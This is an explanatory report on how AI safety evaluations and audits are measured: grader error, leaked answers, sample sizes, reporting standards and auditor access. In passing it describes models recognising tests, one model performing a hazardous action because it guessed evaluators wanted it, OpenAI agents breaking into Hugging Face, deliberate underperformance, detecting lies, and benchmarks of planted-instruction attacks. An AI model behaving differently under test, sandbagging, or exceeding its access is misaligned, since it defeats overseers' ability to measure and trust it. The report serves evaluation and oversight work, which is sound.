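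In one version of the experiment, the researchers told models whether each answer was right and let them try again up to 999 times. This setup, like counting the best of 30 attempts, is more realistic for cyberattacks than for biological weapons.

### Leaked answers and wrong answer keys

Flaws in the items can raise or lower scores. For OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026), engineers reviewed 138 tasks that o3 had failed to solve consistently, out of the benchmark's 500 coding tasks. They found serious flaws in 82 of the 138 (59.4%), such as automated checks that reject correct solutions. A model without inside knowledge could therefore hardly score above 84%, and the best published score was 80.9%.

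Every model that OpenAI examined for leaks could also reproduce details of some tasks or their solutions, which it must have seen in training. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible, worth 6.2 points. The sampling margin for a score of 80.9% on 500 tasks is about 3.4 points, so leaks and faulty checks could each affect the score more than sampling error does.

Adding items to a benchmark can even copy existing errors into it. *Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory* (2026) found that mistakes in two older benchmarks reappeared in later ones, sometimes in many generated variants of the same question.

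Wrong answer keys don't affect all systems equally. *Pervasive Annotation Errors Break Text-to-SQL Benchmarks and Leaderboards* (2026) corrected a benchmark for writing database queries. For one system, at least 26 answers changed from wrong to right and 4 from right to wrong. For another, the figures were 9 and 3. The corrections substantially changed the systems' ranking.

### Correcting for grader error

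Most large safety tests use an AI grader, which makes two kinds of mistake. Let s be the probability that it flags a real failure, c the probability that it passes a harmless answer, and θ the true failure rate. The expected measured rate is

m = sθ + (1 − c)(1 − θ)

If a grader flags 90% of failures (s) and passes 96% of harmless answers (c), a true failure rate of 1% appears as 4.9%. Halving the true rate to 0.5% lowers the measured rate only to 4.4%, because most of the flagged answers are harmless. At high failure rates the measured rate is too low instead, and a true rate of 80% appears as 73%.

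Solving for θ gives the correction that Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, recommend:

θ = (m + c − 1)/(s + c − 1)

The evaluator estimates s and c by having people label some answers that the grader has also judged. Suppose the grader flags 120 of 2,000 test answers, or 6%. People label another 500 answers, of which 100 are real failures and 400 are harmless. The grader flags 90 of the failures and 16 of the harmless answers, so s is 90% and c is 96%. The corrected failure rate is (0.06 + 0.96 − 1)/(0.90 + 0.96 − 1), or 2.3%.

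| Method | Estimate | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| No correction | 6.0% | 5.0% to 7.1% |
| Correction with 500 human labels | 2.3% | 0% to 4.7% |
| Same, with unlimited test answers | 2.3% | 0% to 4.3% |
| Same as the second row, but with 4,000 harmless answers labelled | 2.3% | 1.0% to 3.9% |

The corrected interval is more than twice as wide as the uncorrected one, because s and c are also estimated from a sample. The two intervals don't overlap. Adding more human labels narrows the corrected interval, but adding more test answers hardly does.

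In simulations by Lee and colleagues, uncorrected intervals almost never contained the true rate, while corrected ones did so about 95% of the time. The correction requires the grader to make mistakes at the same rates in the labelled set and the test, though the labelled set can contain a larger share of failures. With the graders Lee and colleagues tried on one set of real conversations, using the human labels alone would have been more precise than using the correction.

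### What an audit's interval covers

The correction requires people to agree on what counts as a failure, which is difficult for a concept such as deception. *ASSERT* (Fogliato, Palia and colleagues, 2026) audited three models for deception in conversation, using 120 transcripts per model and three AI graders. The table shows the share of transcripts that each grader rated as free of deception.

| Grader | Score of GPT-5.5 | Score of Opus 4.7 | Score of Grok 4.3 |
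|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 82% | 64% | 50% |
| Opus 4.7 | 80% | 97% | 67% |
| Grok 4.3 | 95% | 99% | 97% |

GPT-5.5 came first, second or last depending on the grader. One grader gave it 82%, with a 95% Wilson interval of 74% to 88%, while another gave the same transcripts 95%, which is outside that interval. When the team generated new transcripts with the same settings, the score stayed between 82% and 87%. Graders with similar totals can also disagree about individual transcripts. Two of the graders differed by only two points on GPT-5.5, but of the 36 transcripts that at least one of them flagged, both flagged only 10.

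Fogliato and colleagues explain that their intervals cover only random variation in which transcripts were sampled, assuming that the transcripts are independent. The intervals don't account for grader error, the choice of criteria or any difference between the test and real use. They may also understate the sampling variation, because transcripts from the same template resemble one another.

Wrongly failed transcripts also become more common as criteria are added. A transcript fails if it breaks any applicable criterion, so a grader that wrongly flags each of ten criteria 2% of the time, independently, would fail about 18% of flawless transcripts.

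### What four safety benchmarks measure

If a benchmark measures something other than what its name suggests, even a faultless grader can't fix the problem. *Safety, or Just Capability?*, the July 2026 audit, examined four benchmarks for AI agents.

| Benchmark | What it measures | Problem with the score |
|---|---|---|
| R-Judge | Recognising unsafe behaviour in stored transcripts | A model that always answers "unsafe" scores 0.690 |
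| InjecAgent | Resisting instructions planted in the output of tools | It counts only valid outputs, which range from 39% to 100% by model |
| AgentHarm | Completing few steps of harmful tasks | A failed attempt counts as safe |
| AgentDojo | Resisting planted instructions while doing useful work | Only five models had results, too few to compare with other benchmarks |

R-Judge's main score is F1, which combines precision (the share of "unsafe" verdicts that are right) and recall (the share of unsafe transcripts found). A model that always answers "unsafe" has a recall of 1 and a precision of 52.7%, the share of transcripts that are unsafe. Its F1 is 2 × 0.527/(1 + 0.527), or 0.690. Five of 21 real models scored lower, although all five could partly tell safe transcripts from unsafe ones.

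On InjecAgent, a small Llama model gave valid outputs for only 116 of 300 items. It resisted 32% of the attacks in those 116 items, with a sampling interval of 24% to 41%. Across all 300 items, the rate would be 12% if every invalid output counted as a failure, or 74% if every one counted as a success.

One model had the best safety score of 18 models on AgentHarm, yet it recognised only 4% of the harmless transcripts in R-Judge as harmless. A shortage of items is unlikely to explain the disagreement between benchmarks, since the rankings barely changed when the researchers resampled the items.

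### Test prompts and real use

In *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, Kaur compared the prompts of AdvBench and HarmBench with 9,089 real user queries. On two measures of similarity, the benchmark prompts were 3.1 to 3.5 times as similar to one another as to the real queries. This is weaker evidence of a problem than it sounds, because the queries came from ordinary use and a test of harmful requests ought to look different. The right comparison for catastrophic misuse would be a large collection of real attacks, but Kaur knows of no public one.

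Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Young (2026) argue in *Questionnaire Responses Do Not Capture the Safety of AI Agents* that a model's answer about a short hypothetical scenario is poor evidence of how it would act as an agent. A questionnaire might state that the company will replace the model tomorrow and ask whether it would copy itself. A real agent would have to infer the planned replacement from emails and files, and could copy itself without anyone offering it the choice. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Young acknowledge that their evidence is preliminary.

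### Models that recognise a test

Models can often tell tests from real use. In *EvalDetectBench*, Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) asked 12 models to classify 746 transcripts as tests or real use. AUROCs ranged from 0.76 to 0.89, and the newest model from each of the three major developers did better than its predecessors. Bengio and colleagues warn that dangerous capabilities could go undetected as a result.

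A model may be able to recognise a test without behaving differently in it. In *SayDo* (2026), a safety test for models that control robots, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash acted unsafely in 24% of episodes where its reasoning mentioned a possible test, compared with 39% of the others. If suspicion caused the whole difference and arose in a fifth of episodes, the measured rate would be 36%, three points below the rate without suspicion. If it arose in every episode, the error would be 15 points, and running more episodes would not reveal it.

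But the episodes may have differed in other ways, and *SayDo* found no systematic effect on outcomes. In one case a model suspected it was being tested, decided that the evaluators probably wanted the hazardous action, and carried it out. Other evidence is mixed. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) cites experiments in which altering a model's internal sense of being tested changed its behaviour, though the size and direction of the change varied between models. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites a study by Knecht and colleagues in which reasoning models behaved much the same whether or not they said they were being tested.

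### Why sample size still matters

Researchers need adequate samples to measure bias. Detecting a difference like the one in *SayDo*, 24% against 39%, with 80% power takes about 147 independent episodes of each kind. McFadyen and colleagues had only 12 research-level mathematics problems, so a score of 50% on them would give an interval of 25% to 75% for the score on similar problems.

The audit of agent benchmarks nearly reported a false conflict between R-Judge and AgentHarm for this reason. The correlation between their scores was −0.64 across seven models but +0.02 across 18. When the researchers drew random sets of seven from the 18, a quarter of the sets had a correlation of at least 0.5 in either direction. The audit also found no link between safety scores and success at ordinary tasks after allowing for general knowledge, but it could have missed a moderate one because its minimum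 detectable correlation was about 0.62.

On a 33-question test with a five-point bias, bias and sampling error together produce a typical error of about 10 points, and removing the bias would lower it only to 8.7. With the same bias, the two contribute equally at 100 questions, and at 1,000 nearly all the error is bias. Sampling error is therefore the smaller problem for large benchmarks, but often not for the short tests and small trials behind many claims about dangerous capabilities.

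### Does one success prove a capability?

Some evaluators argue that sample size is irrelevant once a model has done something dangerous, because one success proves that it can. Kaur gives a formal version of this argument. If an incapable model would appear to succeed with probability ε, a reproduced success multiplies the odds that the model is capable by 1/ε. (This assumes that the procedure would always find the capability if it existed.)

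How strongly a reported success supports the capability claim depends on ε, the grader's false-positive rate. An evaluator who initially gives the capability a 1% chance should raise that to 91% after a reported success if ε is 0.1%, but only to 17% if ε is 5%. A long search also gives the grader more chances to report a false success. The same grader may repeat its mistake on a second look, so the evaluator needs fresh attempts and an independent check, such as running the exploit.

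A model can succeed at a task without using the skill the task is meant to test. GPT-5.2 drew on its memory of the software's release notes to solve one of the near-impossible coding tasks, so its success was poor evidence of programming skill. The difference between recall and skill may matter less for weapons, because a recalled recipe can be as dangerous as an original one.

With those checks, one success is enough to refute the claim that a model can't do a particular task, but it reveals little about how often the model succeeds. One success in 1,000 independent attempts gives a 95% Wilson interval of 0.02% to 0.56%, and readers can't calculate an interval if the evaluator doesn't publish the number of attempts. At a success rate of 0.1%, an attacker who can automate 1,000 attempts has a 63% chance of at least one success. Someone who needs weeks of laboratory work to test each answer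 would probably never succeed.

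## What evidence should an auditor demand?

The evidence an auditor should demand depends on how likely the danger seemed before testing and how much harm missing it would cause. These two factors determine how far the results must shift the odds before release makes sense. The auditor also needs enough detail to check the results, and several recent standards describe what a developer should disclose.

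### From costs to a sample size

Suppose a model is either dangerous or acceptable. In *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, Kaur compares the expected cost of releasing it with the expected cost of delay. Release is the better choice if

P(dangerous) × cost of a missed danger ≤ P(acceptable) × cost of a needless delay

where both probabilities take the test results into account. Let L be the cost of a missed danger divided by the cost of a needless delay. Rearranging shows that the odds of danger after the test must be at most 1/L. Those odds equal the prior odds O times the likelihood ratio of the result, so the ratio must be at most

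τ = 1/(L × O)

If the prior odds are even and a missed danger is 100 times as bad as a delay, τ is 0.01, so the results must be at least 100 times as probable for an acceptable model as for a dangerous one. An auditor who puts the odds of danger at 1 to 100, but considers a missed danger 10,000 times as bad as a delay, needs equally strong evidence.

Kaur applies this to the halving test from the section on tests without failures, in which an acceptable model fails half as often as a dangerous one. With a τ of 0.01, the auditor needs 915 clean trials if the dangerous model fails in 1% of trials, 9,204 if it fails in 0.1% and 92,097 if it fails in 0.01%.

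The other inputs matter much less, because the sample size depends on the logarithm of τ. At a failure rate of 1%, raising the cost ratio from 100 to 1,000 increases the required number of trials from 915 to 1,372. Raising the prior probability of danger from 50% to 90% instead increases it from 915 to 1,351. Auditors who disagree about the costs by a factor of ten can therefore roughly agree on the size of the test.

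If an auditor demanded 915 clean trials, a model with an acceptable failure rate of 0.5% would pass only 1% of the time. A sequential test like the one described earlier tolerates some failures and passes the model when the likelihood ratio falls to 0.01. This takes about 3,000 trials on average for a model that fails 0.5% of the time and about 1,060 for one that fails 0.1%. A model with a 1% failure rate has at most a 1% chance of ever passing.

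A fixed 5% significance level is a poor substitute because it ignores the prior odds and the harm each kind of error would cause. At that level, 299 clean trials are enough to reject a failure rate of 1%, but in the halving test they only divide the odds of danger by 4.5. Starting from even odds, the model would still have an 18% chance of being dangerous. If releasing a dangerous model is 100 times as harmful as delaying a safe one, the expected harm from releasing this model would be about 22 times that from delaying it.

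The 5% level can also be too strict. If the prior odds of danger are 1 to 1,000 and missing a danger is only ten times as bad as a delay, release already has a lower expected loss than delay, and the auditor doesn't need a test.

The developer should not be the only one to choose the cost ratio. It bears much of the cost of a delay but only a small part of the harm from an epidemic, so the ratio it chooses will tend to be too low. A regulator could set the ratio, or the auditor could report whether the verdict changes across a range of ratios.

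### What existing standards require

In *STREAM (ChemBio)*, McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025) set out 28 criteria for reporting chemical and biological benchmark tests, after consulting 23 outside experts. A developer's report must state the number of "unique questions or other items". For full marks, it must also state the number of runs and, if the developer used only part of a test, explain how it chose the items. The report must also give a confidence interval or another measure of uncertainty, explain which scores would show that a capability is present or absent, and say whether the developer chose those scores before testing.

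The report must also state what evidence "could have significantly changed the conclusion(s)". For full marks, it must say whether the developer registered this interpretation in advance, publicly or with a credible third party. A developer could apparently answer "no" and still get full marks. The criteria cover only the quality of reporting, so a ten-question test can also get full marks.

One of the standard's examples shows why an auditor should ask what an interval covers. McCaslin and colleagues imagine a model that scores 47.3%, with an interval of 42.1% to 52.5% from ten runs. That width matches variation between runs alone. If the test has 48 questions, as in another example, an interval for the model's score on similar questions could be as wide as 34% to 61%. In a third example, a score below 60% is strong evidence that the capability is absent. The narrow interval seems to support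 that conclusion because it is entirely below 60%, but the wide one includes 60%.

Kaur proposes a template with 22 entries for tests that find no failures. The entries include the number of independent trials, the number of answers per prompt and the correlation between related trials. The developer must also state the cost ratio and prior odds behind its threshold, and how often the test detects the danger in a model known to have it. Kaur wants developers to register the categories of harm, the detectable failure rates, the sampling method and the decision rule before deciding whether to release the model.

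In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) define four levels of assurance for an audit as a whole, based on the auditor's time, access and methods. The lowest level involves a few weeks to a few months of testing through a model's ordinary interface, plus access to several versions of the model and the ability to turn off some safeguards. They recommend it as a baseline for advanced AI. The second level takes at least several months and includes partial access to the model's internals, interviews with staff and a check for deliberate underperformance. They recommend it as a near-term goal for the leading companies. The top two levels, which aim to detect deception by the company itself, are not yet feasible.

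At the second level, auditors repeat a sample of the developer's own tests. The size of that sample matters too. If a developer had misreported 10% of a large number of tests, repeating five at random would uncover a problem only 41% of the time, and a 95% chance would take 29. (This assumes that a repeat always reveals the misreporting.)

In *NeurIPS Should Require Reproducibility Standards for Frontier AI Safety Claims*, Vishwarupe, Flechais and colleagues (2026) propose rules for conference papers. Authors would list each safety claim with its scope, the materials needed to check it and any uncertainty caused by limited access or changes to the model. If the materials are too sensitive to publish, a confidential panel or approved auditors would examine them. If even that is impossible, the authors could still mention the result but not use it to claim that a model is "below threshold".

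| Source | Sample | Uncertainty | Limits on the conclusion |
|---|---|---|---|
| McCaslin and colleagues | Number of items and runs | Confidence interval or similar | Results that would have changed it |
| Kaur | Independent trials, failures and related trials | Upper bounds, with and without a correction for related trials | Likelihood ratio required by costs and prior odds |
| Brundage and colleagues | Auditor's own tests and repeats of the developer's | Overall level of assurance | Findings lapse when their assumptions fail |
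| Vishwarupe and colleagues | Materials for rerunning the test | Effects of limited access and of changes to the model | Weaker claims if nobody outside can check |

None of these four documents is law. Article 55 of the EU's AI Act, as Vishwarupe and colleagues quote it, requires providers of the most powerful models to use standardised protocols "reflecting the state of the art", a phrase that does not specify a sample size.

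Audits are about to become more common in the United States. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, reported in September that six AI companies had made voluntary commitments on internal controls, audits and board oversight. According to Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, the companies are OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and SpaceX. They agreed to hire external auditors by 31 December and set dates in January for standards on internal controls. It is too early to know whether those standards will cover sample sizes or error rates. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, asks who will audit the auditors. The question is fair, although Desai heads a firm that sells accredited AI assurance and has a commercial interest in the answer. Brundage and colleagues recommend a non-profit body that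 can revoke an auditor's accreditation.

### Can more data replace access?

Auditors may get little access even after a serious incident. When OpenAI agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, the only outside investigation was six days of work by three researchers at OpenAI's offices. In *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?*, Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026) report that the investigators had to keep to seven agreed questions and could not query the main model involved.

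Goyal, Cen and Ho measured how far an auditor can make up for limited access with more data or computing power. They trained small neural networks as auditors, giving them different amounts of each resource. In one task, the networks had to recognise lies that four language models told when instructed to deceive. Some networks received only a model's replies and the probabilities of its words, while others also received activations from one or more of its hidden layers, the intermediate steps of its computation. The table shows approximate averages across the language models.

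| Transcripts for training | AUROC without hidden layers | AUROC with one hidden layer |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.73 | 0.92 |
| 3,000 | 0.90 | 0.98 |

On average, access to one hidden layer helped slightly more than having 30 times as many transcripts. Access to more layers added almost nothing. For Mistral, one of the four models, extra data could fully make up for the missing access. The comparison may understate the value of data, because the 3,000 transcripts came from only about 315 different statements.

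This trade-off holds only for the kind of lie in the training data. With all the data and full access, the average AUROC was 0.99 on that kind of lie but 0.67 on others, and adding transcripts usually made detection of other lies slightly worse. An auditor looking for deception in general should therefore ask for data covering more kinds of deception before asking for more examples of the same kind.

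Whether an auditor should ask for more queries or deeper access also depends on the claim. In a second task, the auditor had to detect whether a developer was passing off a model's response to one input as its response to another. With only the final yes-or-no predictions, the auditor did about as well as chance (an AUROC of about 0.5), however many queries it made. In a third task, the auditor estimated how much a classifier's average prediction differed between two groups of people. Extra queries reduced the error by 0.04 to 0.10 for all but the smallest networks, while deeper access reduced it by only 0.01 to 0.03. These two experiments used tiny artificial classifiers, so the numbers won't carry over to large models. But the results suggest asking for more queries when a claim concerns average outputs, and for internal access when the developer could be hiding something.

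### Two thresholds for circuits

An auditor with internal access can check interpretability claims, such as whether a circuit is stable. Méloux and colleagues suggest calling a circuit stable if the average Jaccard index between circuits found on at least 100 resampled sets of prompts is above 0.8. They describe this threshold as tentative, and their own circuits fell well short of it.

The threshold is hard to meet for small circuits. Two ten-edge circuits pass if they share nine edges (an index of 0.82) but fail if they share eight (0.67). The threshold is far too easy to meet for very large circuits, since two random circuits that each contain 90% of a model's edges would also reach 0.82. More resamples don't add prompts, so a circuit based on 20 prompts could pass with 1,000 resamples and still fail on new prompts. The auditor should therefore also ask for the circuit's size, its accuracy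 on new prompts and the index for random circuits of the same size.

Mahale proposes a threshold for the conclusion instead of the edges. The analyst tries every defensible combination of settings, as Mahale did for GPT-2 small, and uses published code to turn each circuit into a statement. A company could file the most common statement with a regulator only if it holds in at least 80%, 90% or 95% of the analyses, depending on the regulator's tolerance. For GPT-2 small, the most common statement held in 41.1% of the analyses. Mahale also tried coarser and finer wordings for two kinds of reader. Even the simplest wording, with only two possible statements, reached 72.9%, below the lowest threshold.

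The 80% version is weaker than it sounds, because two randomly chosen analyses could still disagree roughly a third of the time, compared with about 10% of the time at 95%. The result also depends on how the analyst treats failed analyses. If Mahale had counted the combinations that produced no acceptable circuit as disagreeing with the most common statement, that statement's share would have fallen to 19.6%.

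A company could also pass by choosing a vague statement or by listing many nearly identical settings, so the auditor should approve both the wording and the list before the analysis starts. Mahale's proposal is the more useful of the two for regulation because it tests the sentence a company would file. But agreement between analyses doesn't make that sentence true, and little evidence supports the exact number used for either threshold.

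### Cost, secrecy and gaming

Meeting these demands can be expensive. An automated test of 92,097 prompts may be affordable, but a laboratory trial with hundreds of people often won't be. The cost-based rule helps because it requires less evidence when the stakes are low. Stopping early and using more effective attacks can also reduce the number of trials. When the required test is still too large, the auditor should accept a weaker claim or ask for stronger safeguards. Reporting is a much smaller burden, and McCaslin and colleagues found that a few sentences can satisfy many of their criteria.

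Developers have a serious reason to object to publishing the details of weapons tests. McCaslin and colleagues let a developer withhold sensitive details if it shares them with an independent body, such as a government AI safety institute, and publishes that body's statement. The body should state exactly what it checked. For example, "we counted 322 questions and recalculated the interval" is more useful to readers than "we reviewed the test" because it confirms the sample size without revealing a question.

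The strictest rule in the NeurIPS proposal may go too far when applied outside a conference. A government laboratory might be the only body allowed to test how much a model helps with a particular pathogen, and its finding could be good evidence for a regulator even if no academic reviewer is allowed to see the test. But a developer shouldn't expect anyone to rely on evidence that it lets nobody check.

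Developers may also try to game any published threshold. They could train on the test questions, repeat a test until they pass, or define harm so narrowly that few answers count as harmful. Registering the plan and logging every attempt makes repeated testing harder to hide. The auditor can reduce the other two risks by writing new questions and choosing the scoring rule. Brundage and colleagues want auditors to have this freedom, and warn that audits could otherwise become a box-ticking exercise.

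An auditor should still be able to consider surprising results when a study has been registered. McCaslin and colleagues allow developers to change their interpretation if they acknowledge the change. An auditor can also ask for a dated list of departures from the plan, like the one Mahale kept, which records whether each decision was made before or after seeing the affected result.

### Evidence that resists counting

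Much of the evidence about the most advanced models is judgement, such as researchers' experience of working with a model. An auditor can still ask how probable that evidence would be if the model were dangerous. If staff would probably have had the same experience with a dangerous model, their confidence should hardly change the odds that this one is dangerous, however many of them agree. Kaur hopes to extend the mathematics to whole safety arguments but doubts that it would work for real ones, which mix numbers and judgement.

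METR's reviews of Anthropic's risk reports show how an outside body handles such a mixture. In May, METR (2026) found that Anthropic's February report did not adequately support its conclusion about the risk of models automating AI research. In October, METR reviewed the section of a later report where Anthropic argued that misalignment posed a low risk of catastrophe. METR's best guess was that Anthropic was right, mainly because its models were not capable enough to cause one. But METR thought the evidence fell far short of ruling out misalignment, and it doubted that Anthropic's methods would have revealed a higher risk if there had been one.

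The two parts of the October verdict are consistent. Limited capabilities make the prior odds of catastrophe low, and a clean record barely changes those odds because detection methods are weak. If monitoring missed 70% of dangerous models and never raised a false alarm, a clean record would lower the probability of danger only from 50% to 41%. A verdict that depends on limited capabilities also needs a new review for each more capable model.

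METR also saw examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public report, and these examples made the company's monitoring look weaker than the public evidence suggested. An auditor should therefore ask for the failures a developer left out as well as the average results.

### A request list for one claim

Suppose a developer claims that, with safeguards on, its model gives useful help in response to fewer than 1% of requests about biological weapons. The auditor starts from even odds, uses a cost ratio of 100 and compares a failure rate of 1% with one of 0.5%. The auditor could ask for:

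1. **The scope of the claim.** The developer identifies the exact model and safeguards, the kinds of request it covers and what counts as useful help. It includes a typical question, redacted if necessary.
2. **A plan registered before testing.** The model passes when the likelihood ratio falls to 0.01. If this hasn't happened after 6,000 independent requests, the result is inconclusive.
3. **The full counts.** These include requests, groups of related requests, runs per request and failures. If requests come in groups of ten with a correlation of 0.1 within each group, the 3,000 independent requests expected for a model with a 0.5% failure rate become about 5,700.
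4. **A log of every attempt.** It covers abandoned tests and tests of earlier versions, with the reason for each change.
5. **A check on the grader.** People review every answer that the AI grader flagged, and the developer runs the grader on at least 100 answers known to be harmful. If it catches all 100, its miss rate is probably below 3%.
6. **A positive control.** The developer runs the same test on a version of the model that is known to give such help, and reports how often the test detects it.
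7. **Access for new questions.** The auditor writes and runs 300 unseen requests. If the model failed on 3% of unfamiliar requests, the auditor would expect about nine failures.
8. **Independent attack campaigns.** Expert teams start from scratch each time, and the developer reports the number of campaigns, their length and every success. The benchmark alone says little about determined attackers.
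9. **Disagreements and an expiry rule.** The developer describes any internal dissent and the results that would have changed its conclusion. It also lists the changes to the model, its tools or its safeguards that would require a new test.
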